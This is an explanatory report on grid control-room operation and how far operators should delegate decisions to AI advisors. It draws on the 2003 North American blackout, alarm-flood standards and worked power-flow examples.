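# How much decision authority grid operators should cede to AI advisors

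## What grid operators decide and how much time they have

A grid company runs the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power plants towards customers across a region or a country. It is called a transmission system operator (TSO) in Europe and an ISO or RTO in much of North America. The operators are the people on shift in its control room. They watch flows and voltages, prepare for equipment failures and order changes when something goes wrong. At ERCOT, the grid company for most of Texas, they handle about 1,250 generating units and the supply of more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

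Some control rooms now also have AI advisors, programs that use machine learning, AI search or a language model to propose actions on the grid. Operators can keep all the decision authority, meaning the power to decide which action the grid company takes, or the company can give some of it to the software. That choice depends heavily on how long a given decision can wait, which is mostly determined by physics.

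### Balance, heat and voltage

Electricity is expensive to store in bulk, so power plants have to generate it at the moment customers use it, though batteries have begun to relax this constraint. Any mismatch between generation and use changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. All the conventional generators in a connected region spin in step. When customers draw more power than the plants put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency falls across the whole region within seconds. For example, the sudden loss of one large generator in Kentucky can cause a dip from Miami to Toronto, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of FERC, the US federal energy regulator. Large frequency deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine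 blades.

A balanced grid can still be in trouble if its lines carry too much power. Doubling the current through a line quadruples the heat. The metal expands as it heats, which makes the line sag. If it sags too close to a tree, the current can jump the gap and cause a short circuit, or fault. Because the metal takes some minutes to heat up, lines have several ratings. NYISO's *39 OATT Att GG Transmission Facility Ratings*, part of the rulebook of New York's grid company, defines a normal rating for continuous use, a long-term emergency rating for up to four hours and a short-term emergency rating for 15 minutes or less.

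Electric power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is roughly their resistance to alternating current, so operators cannot steer it down a chosen line. If 900 megawatts (MW) flows over two parallel lines and one has half the impedance of the other, that line carries 600 MW and the other 300 MW, regardless of how much each is rated to carry. To relieve an overloaded line, an operator usually has to change the output of power plants at either end of the network or switch equipment to change the paths.

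Operators also have to keep voltage within limits. Motors, transformers and power lines need reactive power, which does no useful work but sustains the electric and magnetic fields they depend on. It does not travel well over long distances, so generators and special devices have to supply it locally. A shortage makes the voltage fall, in bad cases uncontrollably, while an excess can raise it until insulation fails and arcs form.

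These limits explain how a single failure can grow into a blackout. When a line trips, its circuit breakers open and disconnect it, and its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines. If one of those was already near its limit, it can heat up, sag into a tree and trip too, leaving even more power for the remaining lines to carry. Engineers call this kind of sequence a cascade. The blackout of August 2003, which hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, began with line failures of this sort. In the cascade that blacked out Iberia in April 2025, the voltage rose too high.

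### N-1 security, with numbers

The main defence against cascades is the N-1 security rule, under which a grid must be able to lose any single major element, such as a line, a transformer or a large generator, without overloads or collapse. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) calls planning for the unexpected the central organising principle of reliability management.

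For example, two identical lines might bring power to a city, each able to carry 600 MW continuously, 750 MW for four hours and 900 MW for 15 minutes. If the city is importing 1,000 MW, each line carries 500 MW, and every measurement on the operator's screen is normal. But the grid is insecure, because if one line trips, the other has to carry all 1,000 MW, which exceeds even its 15-minute rating.

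An operator can prevent this by cutting imports to 750 MW and starting power plants in the city to supply the other 250 MW. Each line then carries 375 MW, less than two thirds of its capacity, and the city pays for more expensive local electricity to guard against a failure that probably won't happen today. Steps that remove or prevent an overload or a voltage problem are called remedial actions.

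The operator could meet demand more cheaply by allowing imports of 900 MW and relying on the 15-minute rating. If one line trips, the other can carry the full 900 MW, provided that someone reduces its load by at least 150 MW within 15 minutes. The operator can import the extra 150 MW of cheap power only if it is confident that this correction will come in time. Faster and more dependable decisions therefore save money even on days when nothing fails, which is a large part of the commercial case for automating them. However, under this arrangement a slow or mistaken decision after a line trips could cause a blackout.

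Operators must also restore N-1 security after each failure, because losing one line creates a new worst case, the loss of a second. The North American rules that the Task Force described gave operators at most 30 minutes to return flows and voltages to normal limits and prepare the grid for the next failure. FERC's staff gave the same figure two decades later. Some areas also prepare for two simultaneous losses, for instance where one lightning strike could take out two lines on the same towers. The Task Force wrote in 2004 that a few areas did this, and FERC wrote in 2024 that most do.

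### The picture on the screen

Operators know the grid almost entirely through their energy management system, the control-room software that gathers measurements and runs calculations on them. Instruments at substations and power plants send it telemetry on flows, voltages and switch positions. Most systems poll these instruments one after another every two to six seconds, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. The readings are therefore never from quite the same instant, and some are wrong or missing.

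A program called the state estimator turns these readings into one consistent picture. It works from a model of the network and looks for the set of voltages, at every point in that model, that best fits all the measurements together. In the usual method the program minimises

Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

where x stands for the unknown voltages, zᵢ for a measurement, hᵢ(x) for the value that the measurement ought to have if x were true, and σᵢ for the typical error of that instrument. Say that the meter at one end of a line shows 500 MW going in and the meter at the other end shows 430 MW coming out. A line loses a few megawatts to heat, not 70, so one of the meters must be wrong, and measurements on the neighbouring lines usually reveal which. The method works because a grid has more measurements than unknowns. It works less well where instruments are sparse, and it can fail badly if the model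 has a line in service that is in fact out.

The estimate feeds the contingency analysis, a program that removes one element from the model, recalculates every flow and voltage, compares the results with the emergency ratings, then restores the element and moves to the next. For the city with two lines importing 1,000 MW, it would show that losing either line would load the other to 1,000 MW, above its limit of 900 MW. Without the program, an operator would have no practical way to notice the problem. Older documents call this program "security analysis"; PJM (2026), the grid company for much of the eastern United States, replaced that term throughout its transmission operations manual in a revision effective May 2026.

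Alarms come last in this chain, though an operator often sees them first. Some go off when a measured value has crossed a limit or a breaker has changed position. Others go off when the contingency analysis finds a violation that would occur if a particular piece of equipment failed, and these depend on the telemetry, the network model and the estimator all being right.

Operators choose among remedial actions such as raising the output of one power plant and lowering that of another, rearranging the connections inside a substation, switching a line in or out, and adjusting the devices that control voltage. Their last resort is load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid. Operators still coordinate much of this work by voice. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) describes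 operators at TenneT, the Dutch and German grid company, who direct switching by telephone and have to organise each plan with colleagues in the room, in substations and at other companies.

### From milliseconds to the day ahead

Automatic equipment responds to short circuits without waiting for an operator. A protective relay, which measures current and voltage at one point, detects the fault and signals a circuit breaker to open. On a high-voltage line, this commonly takes between 50 and 100 milliseconds. Because lightning and branches often cause only brief faults, many relays reconnect the line after a preset delay, then disconnect it again and leave it disconnected if the fault is still there. If the main relays don't clear the fault, back-up relays act, usually on a larger part of the network.

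The loss of a large generator sets off a different sequence, which NERC describes in overlapping phases. Over roughly the first 12 seconds, the inertia of the spinning machines slows the fall in frequency. Meanwhile, governors respond to the drop in generator speed by admitting more steam or water, and over 10 to 60 seconds they stop the decline and steady the frequency below its normal level. If the frequency still falls past a set threshold, relays disconnect pre-selected blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second, which is called automatic load shedding.

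Bringing the frequency back is the job of automatic generation control, a program in the energy management system that adjusts power plants over the next one to ten minutes. At least every six seconds the system computes how far the company is from meeting its obligations. Leaving out small corrections, the formula is

ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

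where ACE is the "area control error" in megawatts, interchange is the net flow out to the neighbours, and B is a negative number that fixes the company's share of the duty to support frequency. In NERC's worked example a company has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW from its neighbours, so the first term is −10. The frequency is 60.01 hertz, slightly high, and B is −50 MW per tenth of a hertz, so the second part of the formula adds 5. The result is −5: the company should be generating 5 MW more, even though a high frequency on its own would suggest generating less. A person could work this out, but hardly every six seconds through a night shift.

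Operators' decisions start to matter after the first minute or so. Their tightest deadlines come from severe overloads. PJM trains its staff to shed load within five minutes if the flow on a line exceeds its "load dump" rating, a level that the line should withstand for 15 minutes without tripping. Operators have 30 minutes to restore N-1 security, and work with a longer horizon is planning. Koster and colleagues observed two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators thought aloud as they worked, and concluded that uncertainty falls as time pressure rises. A day ahead, operators have time to compare plans, but weather forecasts still differ on where the congestion will be. In real time, they can see the problem but have little time to act. Waiting for certainty also leaves them with fewer options, because a gas turbine can start within minutes but a steam plant may need several hours.

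| Typical time | What happens | What settles the action |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 milliseconds | Relays and breakers disconnect a faulty line | Settings that engineers chose beforehand |
| Fractions of a second to seconds | Automatic load shedding, once frequency crosses a threshold | Settings that engineers chose beforehand |
| Seconds to 1 minute | Inertia and governors halt a fall in frequency | Physics and governor settings |
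| 1–10 minutes | Automatic generation control restores frequency | Software, with manual orders from operators |
| 5–15 minutes | Relief of a severe overload | Operators, under written procedures |
| Up to 30 minutes | Return to N-1 security | Operators |
| Hours to a day ahead | Choice of plants to run and plans for congestion | Operators and planners |

Grid companies have always let machines make the decisions at the top of this table without a person approving each one. No grid company asks an operator to approve a relay trip, because the fault could wreck equipment before the operator had read the request. People exercise their authority months or years earlier, when they choose thresholds, delays and the blocks of customers to disconnect.

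Conventional relays are only a limited precedent for AI. A relay applies a fixed rule to a few local measurements, and engineers can test the rule against every type of fault they expect. But it protects its own piece of equipment, not the whole grid. A relay that disconnects an overloaded line may save that line but push neighbouring lines over their limits. An AI advisor works from an estimate of the whole network's state, and its proposals may rest on learned patterns that nobody wrote down as rules.

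Automation has also been moving into decisions made over minutes. *Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025), a Swedish thesis on control-room work, describes how the Nordic grid companies have been automating the activation of one type of balancing reserve, still named the manual frequency restoration reserve, as they shorten electricity trading periods from an hour to 15 minutes. They used to call up this reserve mainly by telephone.

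### Steps of authority

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of people who controlled submersible vehicles from a distance, set out ten levels of automation that are the usual starting point for describing how people and machines can share control. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself. It always tells the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, only if its own rules call for it at level 9, and never at level 10.

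Five steps are enough for grid control, and the city with two lines illustrates them. One line has tripped, the other is carrying 900 MW, and that load has to fall by at least 150 MW within 15 minutes.

- **Advice.** The software shows one or more ways to do it. The operator picks one, or none, and gives the orders.
- **Approval.** The software has a complete plan ready to send. Nothing happens until the operator says yes.
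- **Veto.** The software will send the plan after, say, three minutes unless the operator says no.
- **Bounded delegation.** The software acts alone inside limits that people set beforehand. It might be free to shift up to 200 MW among listed power plants, and barred from disconnecting any customer.
- **Full automation.** The software settles whatever action the situation calls for, load shedding included, and nobody expects a person to step in.

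Approval and veto can look nearly the same on a screen, but they lead to different results when the operator doesn't respond. If the operator is on the telephone and misses the message, the overload stays in place under approval, while under veto the plan runs whether it is good or bad. Which mistake is worse depends on the action and how much time is left.

Bounded delegation has no level of its own on the 1978 scale, which measures how much the computer does but not which situations it may act in. A relay, for example, operates at level 7 or higher for faults on its own line and controls nothing else. Bounded delegation therefore covers a wider range of arrangements than any of the other four steps. With narrow limits it describes a relay, and with very wide limits it is hard to distinguish from full automation, so any proposal for it has to be judged by its limits.

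A single scale also hides the fact that a system can automate some functions more than others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In control rooms, telemetry has almost entirely automated the gathering, and the state estimator and contingency analysis do most of the analysing. Operators still largely choose the remedial action and, when switching is done by telephone, largely carry it out. AI advisors extend automation to the choice of action. Even an operator who keeps full authority over that choice relies on information that software has assembled, and may have no independent way to check it in five minutes.

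Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work rather than just replacing it, and can require them to coordinate in new ways. Researchers dispute how well models of types and levels of automation predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with another researcher's suggestion that these models may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial tasks to the problems of real operating environments. It is safest to treat the five steps as definitions of who may settle an action, because they do not predict whether an operator with three minutes to object will use that time.

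## How operators learn that something is wrong: alarms that fail and alarms that flood

Operators' deadlines for decisions start when equipment fails, whether or not anyone has noticed. An operator who has 15 minutes to relieve an overload but learns of it after ten has five minutes left to choose and carry out a remedial action. Operators mostly learn of trouble from alarms because, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force pointed out, nobody can watch and understand everything that happens on a grid at once.

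### From a measurement to an alarm

Each time new telemetry arrives, the alarm software compares it with the previous readings and with stored limits. A changed breaker position sets off a status alarm, and a value past its limit sets off a limit alarm.

Simply comparing each measurement with its limit would produce many useless alarms. If a line has a limit of 600 MW and its flow wanders between 598 and 602, the alarm will sound every time the flow rises above 600. Engineers therefore often set the alarm to clear only at a lower value, say 590 MW, or make the software wait some seconds before raising it. A longer wait reduces nuisance alarms but also delays warnings of real problems.

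Engineers also give each alarm a priority in advance, normally based on how serious the consequences could be and how quickly someone must respond. When an alarm goes off, it appears in a list on the operator's screen, often with a sound and a colour change on a diagram of the grid, and the system logs it. The operator acknowledges it by pressing a button, but this doesn't show that they have read or understood it. In a simple system the priority is fixed, so the loss of a given line ranks the same on a quiet night as it does when that line is the last one feeding a city.

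An empty alarm list can mean that the grid is healthy or that the alarm software has stopped. In August 2003, operators in Ohio took an empty list to mean that the grid was healthy, but their alarm software had stopped.

### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, in northern Ohio. American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring grid, and several lines connected the two. MISO, the grid company for much of the American Midwest, was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, which meant it watched a wider area for dangers that a single company might miss.

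MISO's tools failed first. At about 12:15 its state estimator gave a solution with unacceptably large errors because the network model showed a line in service that was out. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. While looking for the fault, the analyst had turned off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, and then forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line, outside MISO's area, had tripped and made the model wrong again. At 15:09 an engineer asked about that line, and a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent some 20 minutes trying to make the wrong model fit before a telephone call to PJM showed that the line was out. MISO had both the estimator and the contingency analysis running automatically again by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade.

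FirstEnergy's last valid alarm came in at 14:14. Its alarm software had started to process an event and never finished, and new data piled up until they overflowed the memory reserved for them. The rest of the energy management system kept collecting good measurements and sending them to MISO and AEP, but it had no function to warn anyone that the alarms had stopped.

At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line, which FirstEnergy shared with AEP, touched a tree, tripped and reconnected. AEP telephoned five minutes later to ask about it. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm or log entry for the event. They discussed the call among themselves at 14:51 but did not pursue it, because nothing on their own screens supported AEP's report.

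Meanwhile, at 14:41, the server running the alarm software had failed. The system moved its programs to a back-up server, as designed, including the stalled alarm program. The back-up failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Automatic generation control stopped, with no apparent effect on the blackout, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines at the last valid reading. Each server failure automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer technicians, who did not tell the operators. By 15:08 the technicians had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The technicians did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in.

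Three minutes before the restart, the Harding–Chamberlin line had hit a tree and tripped while carrying 44% of its rated load. FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure, because losing one more line or the Perry nuclear unit would have pushed other lines past their emergency limits. The operators had 30 minutes to correct this but did not know the line was out. At 15:19 AEP called again to say the substation had confirmed that Star–South Canton tripped at 14:27. A FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem.

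At 15:32 a third line, Hanna–Juniper, touched a tree and tripped, shifting more than 1,200 MVA (roughly the same in megawatts) that it had been carrying to Cleveland onto other lines. From 15:35 operators took frequent calls. A power plant reported voltage spikes, FirstEnergy's control centre in Pennsylvania asked whether something had happened, and the Perry plant reported a spike on its main transformer. One FirstEnergy operator thought the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:36 MISO, unaware that Hanna–Juniper had tripped four minutes earlier, called to warn that losing the line would cause an overload.

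The Star–South Canton line tripped for good at 15:41. A minute later an operator told the technicians that nothing seemed to be updating on the computers and that "we've got something seriously sick". According to FirstEnergy, the technicians had not known until then that the alarms were missing. They discussed a complete restart with the operators, who decided against it because the grid was precarious and they would have had even less to work with until the restart finished. Only a complete restart would have fixed the alarms, but FirstEnergy did not learn this until a call with the vendor that night.

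By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was warning a manager that they seemed to be losing the grid. Yet when PJM called at 15:56 about an overload on the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy's staff still believed the main trouble was with AEP. Sammis–Star tripped at 16:05:57, and the blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario.

### Why the telephone calls did not help

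Operators who trust their alarms have good reason to doubt a caller who reports something the alarms do not show. Callers can easily be mistaken. At 15:45, for example, a tree-trimming crew reported the fault it had witnessed but named the wrong line. The operators' reasoning depended on the alarms working, but no operator had checked that they were.

The number of calls should have changed the operators' minds. If each of four independent callers has a one in ten chance of being wrong, all four will be wrong only one time in 10,000. But nobody in the control room was combining the calls, and the Task Force found that operators rarely shared these clues with each other. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those who handled the lines, each kept a separate handwritten log, and the company had no systematic briefing at shift changes. The room also lacked a map board,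 a wall display of the main lines and plants that might have shown the outages without any alarm.

The lack of alarms was another clue. NERC's investigation report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have reached the alarm logger in the hour and a half before operators grew suspicious. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before, and one experienced operator told investigators that this was not unusual. Those failures may have made the missing alarms seem less remarkable.

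NERC treated the missing alarm check as one of several causes, each necessary for the blackout. If FirstEnergy had cut the trees beneath its lines, the three big lines would probably not have failed within 40 minutes of each other in calm weather. If its operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have found the first outage shortly after 15:05 on displays that still worked, and would probably have listened to their neighbours. FirstEnergy also had its own contingency analysis program, but staff ran it by hand because it had caused problems since 1995, and nobody consulted it that afternoon.

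### The load that operators could still have shed

Operators who knew about the overloads did not quickly find a remedy. AEP saw one on Star–South Canton and at 15:35 asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in scheduled power trades across the area. Most such cuts are for 25 to 50 MW, so the operators spent time confirming why this one was so large, and the line tripped while they were still discussing it. These cuts also usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. The investigators later calculated that this one would have made little difference anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only load shedding around Cleveland could have relieved the line.

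The Task Force modelled how much load shedding would have been enough. Shedding 500 MW before 15:41 would have lowered the loading on Star–South Canton from 91% of its emergency rating to 87%, and another 500 MW would have brought it to 81%. This might not have saved the line, which had already touched a tree twice and was about to do so again, but it would have prevented the later loss of Sammis–Star. The amount needed grew as more lines failed, reaching 1,500 MW just before Sammis–Star tripped. That was about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total load that afternoon, compared with the 61,800 MW that the blackout eventually cut off.

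The Task Force concluded that shedding those 1,500 MW in time could have averted the blackout, but its own account gives some reason to doubt that the operators could have done so in the last 20 minutes. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding for such overloads and could disconnect few customers remotely. Its emergency plan was meant for generation shortages and relied on sending people out to switch groups of customers off and on in turn. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. An earlier warning would have helped them more than a faster decision at the end, because at 15:10 they would have had more time and needed to do less. Fear of blame can also make operators hesitate, and the Task Force recommended protecting those who shed load under approved guidelines.

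An AI advisor connected to FirstEnergy's live measurements might have proposed load shedding soon after Hanna–Juniper tripped, since the measurements were sound. An advisor that started its analysis only in response to an alarm would have proposed nothing, because no alarms were appearing.

### When there are too many alarms

MISO's control room, by contrast, did receive alarms for breakers that had opened on FirstEnergy's grid, but the operators missed them. Each alarm identified a breaker, and an operator had to look up which line it belonged to and often which monitored group of lines was affected. Clicking on the alarm did not bring up this information. Around 15:00, MISO's contingency analysis was also listing several hundred violations. Some involved FirstEnergy, and the operators discussed these with PJM. Given the condition of the state estimator the analysis relied on, some of the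 violations may not have been real, and the operators had no quick way to tell which.

Chemical plants and refineries have had numerical guidance on alarm rates for decades. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, classifies an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely acceptable in steady operation, and more than one a minute as very likely unacceptable. It classifies up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. If there are more than 100 in that time, operators can be expected to abandon the alarm system, according to the guide. ISA-18.2, the American standard, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as its example of an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them.

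Alarm rates in real accidents have far exceeded these figures. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. That is about one every five seconds for each operator. In such a flood, operators tend to silence the horn and acknowledge alarms in blocks without reading them, then look for the cause on overview displays or by telephone. This is a sensible way to cope, but an important alarm near the bottom of the list may get no attention.

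Grid disturbances can easily reach such rates, because a single fault sets off many alarms. The Task Force's timeline for northern Ohio lists 13 trips of lines and transformers in the seven minutes after 15:38, counting repeated trips of the same line. A trip normally opens breakers at both ends of a line, so a working alarm system covering the whole area would have raised more than 20 status alarms from these events alone. It would also have raised limit alarms for every line that became overloaded and every substation where the voltage sagged. FirstEnergy's operators didn't face this flood because their alarm software had failed, but if it had recovered at 15:40, they would have gone from receiving no alarms to receiving more than they could read.

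### How often the systems fail now

Control rooms still lose monitoring and control tools fairly regularly. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted 42 failures of energy management systems in North America in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 was downward. In 27 of them, a company completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. Another ten involved the state estimator or the contingency analysis, up from six, and the main reason was faulty modelling of neighbouring grids. Companies have been extending their models beyond their own borders to anticipate problems, which also exposes them to more bad data from their neighbours. MISO's estimator failed in much the same way in 2003.

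From 2020 to 2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC put the systems' availability at 99.992%, which is only about 42 minutes of downtime a year for each system. But 77 minutes is more than twice the 30 minutes that operators have to restore N-1 security, so a typical outage can last through an entire emergency. Failures may also cluster around maintenance. The North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026) includes a regional assessment by the Midwest Reliability Organization, which found only four such events in its area in 2025, averaging 84 minutes, all during or shortly after routine maintenance. A company can prepare for such failures by scheduling maintenance for a quiet period and having extra staff on hand.

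The statistics leave out two kinds of failure. The reporting category covers losses that significantly affect operating decisions for at least 30 minutes, so it excludes shorter ones. Companies also can't report failures that nobody notices. An alarm program that froze on a calm day and recovered at the next restart might never appear in the figures.

Software was the largest cause of outages over the five years, ahead of communications and maintenance. Some outages had mundane causes. NERC described operators whose servers ran in a different control centre and who lost all access to them when the link between the centres failed, in some cases because a software licence had expired. Another company replaced a failed satellite clock, configured the new time source incorrectly and lost all monitoring and control.

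Back-up equipment has also continued to cause trouble. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* lists a 2023 case in which a company lost monitoring because the switchover from one firewall to another was incomplete. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* announced a new case study on the failover of a SCADA system, the part of an energy management system that gathers measurements and transmits commands.

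### Letting software choose what operators see

Programs that thin out alarm floods do three jobs, each with its own risk. The least risky is grouping related alarms. At 15:59 on the day of the blackout, a circuit breaker failed at FirstEnergy's West Akron substation and five lines opened at once. A grouping program could use the alarm times and a map of the connections to present the resulting alarms under one heading, "breaker failure at West Akron", with the details one click away. Engineers have built such programs from hand-written rules since the 1980s. A machine learning version can also learn from past records which alarms tend to occur together, and a language model can summarize the group in a sentence or two. If the grouping is wrong, the operator gets a false explanation but can still check it against the original alarms.

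Ranking reorders the alarms according to the current state of the grid. The program might put a line at the top because the contingency analysis shows that losing it would overload three others, regardless of the priority engineers gave its alarm years ago. This would have helped MISO's operators, who had several hundred violations to sort through. But a flawed model can produce a flawed ranking, and in a flood of alarms operators are unlikely to get to the one ranked 200th.

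Suppression, which removes alarms from the main display, brings the most relief and is the most dangerous. Suppliers may be tempted to advertise the percentage of alarms removed, but that figure is of little use without the percentage of important alarms lost. Suppose a disturbance produces 400 alarms in ten minutes, and five of them matter. An operator would have 1.5 seconds to read each one. A filter that hides 95% of the unimportant alarms would leave about 25 on the screen, still above the ISA threshold but few enough to read. If it also has a 1% chance of hiding each important alarm, and these errors are independent, it will hide at least one of the five in about 5% of such floods.

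The filter's errors probably won't be independent. A program trained on ordinary storms and equipment failures may misjudge every important alarm in an unfamiliar disturbance for the same reason, and large blackouts are too rare to provide many training examples. A good average score on everyday events would therefore be weak evidence of how the filter would perform in a large blackout. Grid companies could test it by replaying recorded disturbances and simulated cascades, especially types absent from its training data, and counting the critical alarms it hides.

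Critics of alarm filters object that they create a new way for operators to miss a problem without any sign of it. The objection is strong in calm conditions, because a filter also removes the clue that FirstEnergy's operators overlooked. NERC's "scores" of routine alarms could mean, for example, 60 in 90 minutes. If they arrive at random, a ten-minute period would pass without one by chance only about once in 800 times, so an attentive operator could become suspicious within ten minutes. A filter that hides 95% of them would leave only three, and even the full 90 minutes would pass without an alarm by chance about one time in 20. Operators would be used to an empty list, and they may also check less once they trust the filter, which is a form of automation bias.

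The objection to filtering is weaker during a flood, because operators who can't read 400 alarms already ignore most of them, and which ones they read depends on where they happen to look. A filter that loses an important alarm in one flood out of 20 could easily miss fewer than they do. It therefore makes sense to filter little on a quiet day, when an operator can read every alarm, and more as the rate of alarms rises.

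Operators can't approve each suppression without reading the alarm, which would defeat the purpose of the filter. A grid company that installs such a filter therefore gives software authority over what its operators notice, even if they keep full authority over every action on the grid. This is bounded delegation, and the company should set its limits as carefully as it would for grid actions. It could let the filter group and rank alarms freely but forbid it to hide certain ones, such as the trip of a major line or a new N-1 violation. Operators should be able to see how many alarms the filter is hiding and open the full list with one action. If the filter stops working, the system should go back to showing every alarm.

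### Checking that the alarms still work

The simplest safeguard against alarms that fail silently is to test the whole chain regularly. Every minute, a separate computer could add a simulated breaker opening to the incoming data and check that the alarm appears on an operator's display. In 2003 such a test would probably have revealed the failure by about 14:16. Without one, the first failure that alerted the technicians to the servers' lost functions came at 14:54. As NERC noted, even if the technicians had communicated perfectly, nobody would have known for at least 40 minutes. The same test should run through any AI filter, using an alarm that the filter must never hide.

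Many systems rely on a weaker check called a heartbeat, a short signal that a program or computer sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still running. PJM (2025) recommended robust heartbeat protocols after a communication failure between control centres cut off monitoring and control. Heartbeats are good at detecting a dead server or a broken link, but they can miss a program that is running but doing nothing useful. FirstEnergy's alarm software was in that state when the diagnostics passed it at 15:08.

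A second server also gives limited protection. FirstEnergy's back-up took over the stalled program and then failed too. If the link between two servers breaks, they may both take control, because neither can tell whether the other server or only the link has failed. PJM recommended using several nodes to avoid this "split-brain" condition, because a majority can then determine which one is in charge. It also advised companies to keep servers at the same site as the operators who depend on them, and to have operations staff at the back-up control centre even during routine work.

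Other remedies cost little. The system can notify operators and technicians of a fault at the same time, and after every restart or maintenance job, technicians can ask the control room to confirm that alarms are arriving. Operators need an overview of the grid that does not depend on the alarm software, and some practice running a shift without alarms, scanning the displays by hand. The Task Force thought operators who knew their alarms had failed could potentially keep controlling the grid this way, though it would be slow and they would have trouble finding the most relevant screens.

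An AI advisor needs the same kind of check on its inputs. If the state estimator has not produced a good solution for ten minutes, the advisor should display this prominently and withhold any recommendation that depends on the estimator. On the afternoon of the blackout, an advisor that relied on MISO's model would have planned as if a line that tripped at 14:02 were still in service.

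## How AI advisors produce a recommendation

Most AI advisors generate candidate actions, simulate how each would affect power flows and voltages, and rank the results. They differ mainly in how they generate the candidates. A search program works through a large set of actions systematically. A program trained by reinforcement learning has learned from simulated practice which actions tend to succeed. A language model can try one action in a simulation, read the result and then choose another, much as an engineer would.

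Much of the research concerns switching, because rearranging the grid costs almost nothing, while paying one power plant to produce more and another to produce less is expensive. A typical substation has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. A switch called a coupler joins the two busbars. Opening it splits the substation into two separate points, which changes the paths that power can take.

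Testing every option is difficult because there are so many combinations. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) reports about 200 ways to rearrange one of seven substations in the north of the Netherlands, 15,000 ways to rearrange two and 600,000 to rearrange three. At one second per simulation, testing all 600,000 would take about a week, and the results would cover only a single moment of the day.

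### One congestion problem, from overload to checked action

Suppose that power plants at a substation called Coast send 1,000 MW to a city through two other substations, North and South. Coast and the city each have a pair of identical lines to North and another pair to South, and a single line, the tie, links North with South. Each paired line can carry 290 MW continuously and 460 MW for 15 minutes. The Coast–South and North–City pairs have twice the impedance of the other two pairs and of the tie, so 200 MW flows from Coast to North, across the tie to South and on to the city. The Coast–North and South–City pairs carry 600 MW each, 20 MW over their continuous limit, and the other two pairs carry 400 MW each.

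One candidate action is to open the tie. To predict the effect quickly, an advisor can use a simplified calculation called DC load flow. Despite the name, it describes an alternating-current grid, but it ignores losses, reactive power and differences in voltage. The flow on a line then depends only on its reactance x (the main part of its impedance) and on the angle θ, which measures how far the voltage wave at one end runs ahead of the wave at the other:

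flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

Because these equations are linear, removing a line changes every other flow by a fixed multiple, L, of what the removed line was carrying:

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the removed line

L for the Coast–North pair can be found from how 1 MW would flow if it entered the grid at North and left at South. The tie would carry 0.6 MW, and 0.2 MW would flow through each of Coast and the city. The 0.2 MW through Coast runs against the existing flow on Coast–North, so L = −0.2 / (1 − 0.6) = −0.5. Opening the tie therefore leaves 600 − 0.5 × 200 = 500 MW on Coast–North. The other three pairs also end up with 500 MW, below their limit of 580 MW.

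In the DC calculation, opening the tie also improves N-1 security. If one Coast–North line failed, its twin would carry 429 MW with the tie open, compared with 474 MW with it closed, which is above the 15-minute limit.

The full calculation, AC power flow, looks for the voltage v and the angle θ at every substation that make real and reactive power balance everywhere. For real power at substation i the condition is

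Pᵢ = vᵢ Σⱼ vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

where G and B describe the electrical properties of the connections and θᵢⱼ is the difference in angle between two substations. A similar equation covers reactive power. A program usually solves these equations by starting from a guess and correcting it until everything balances.

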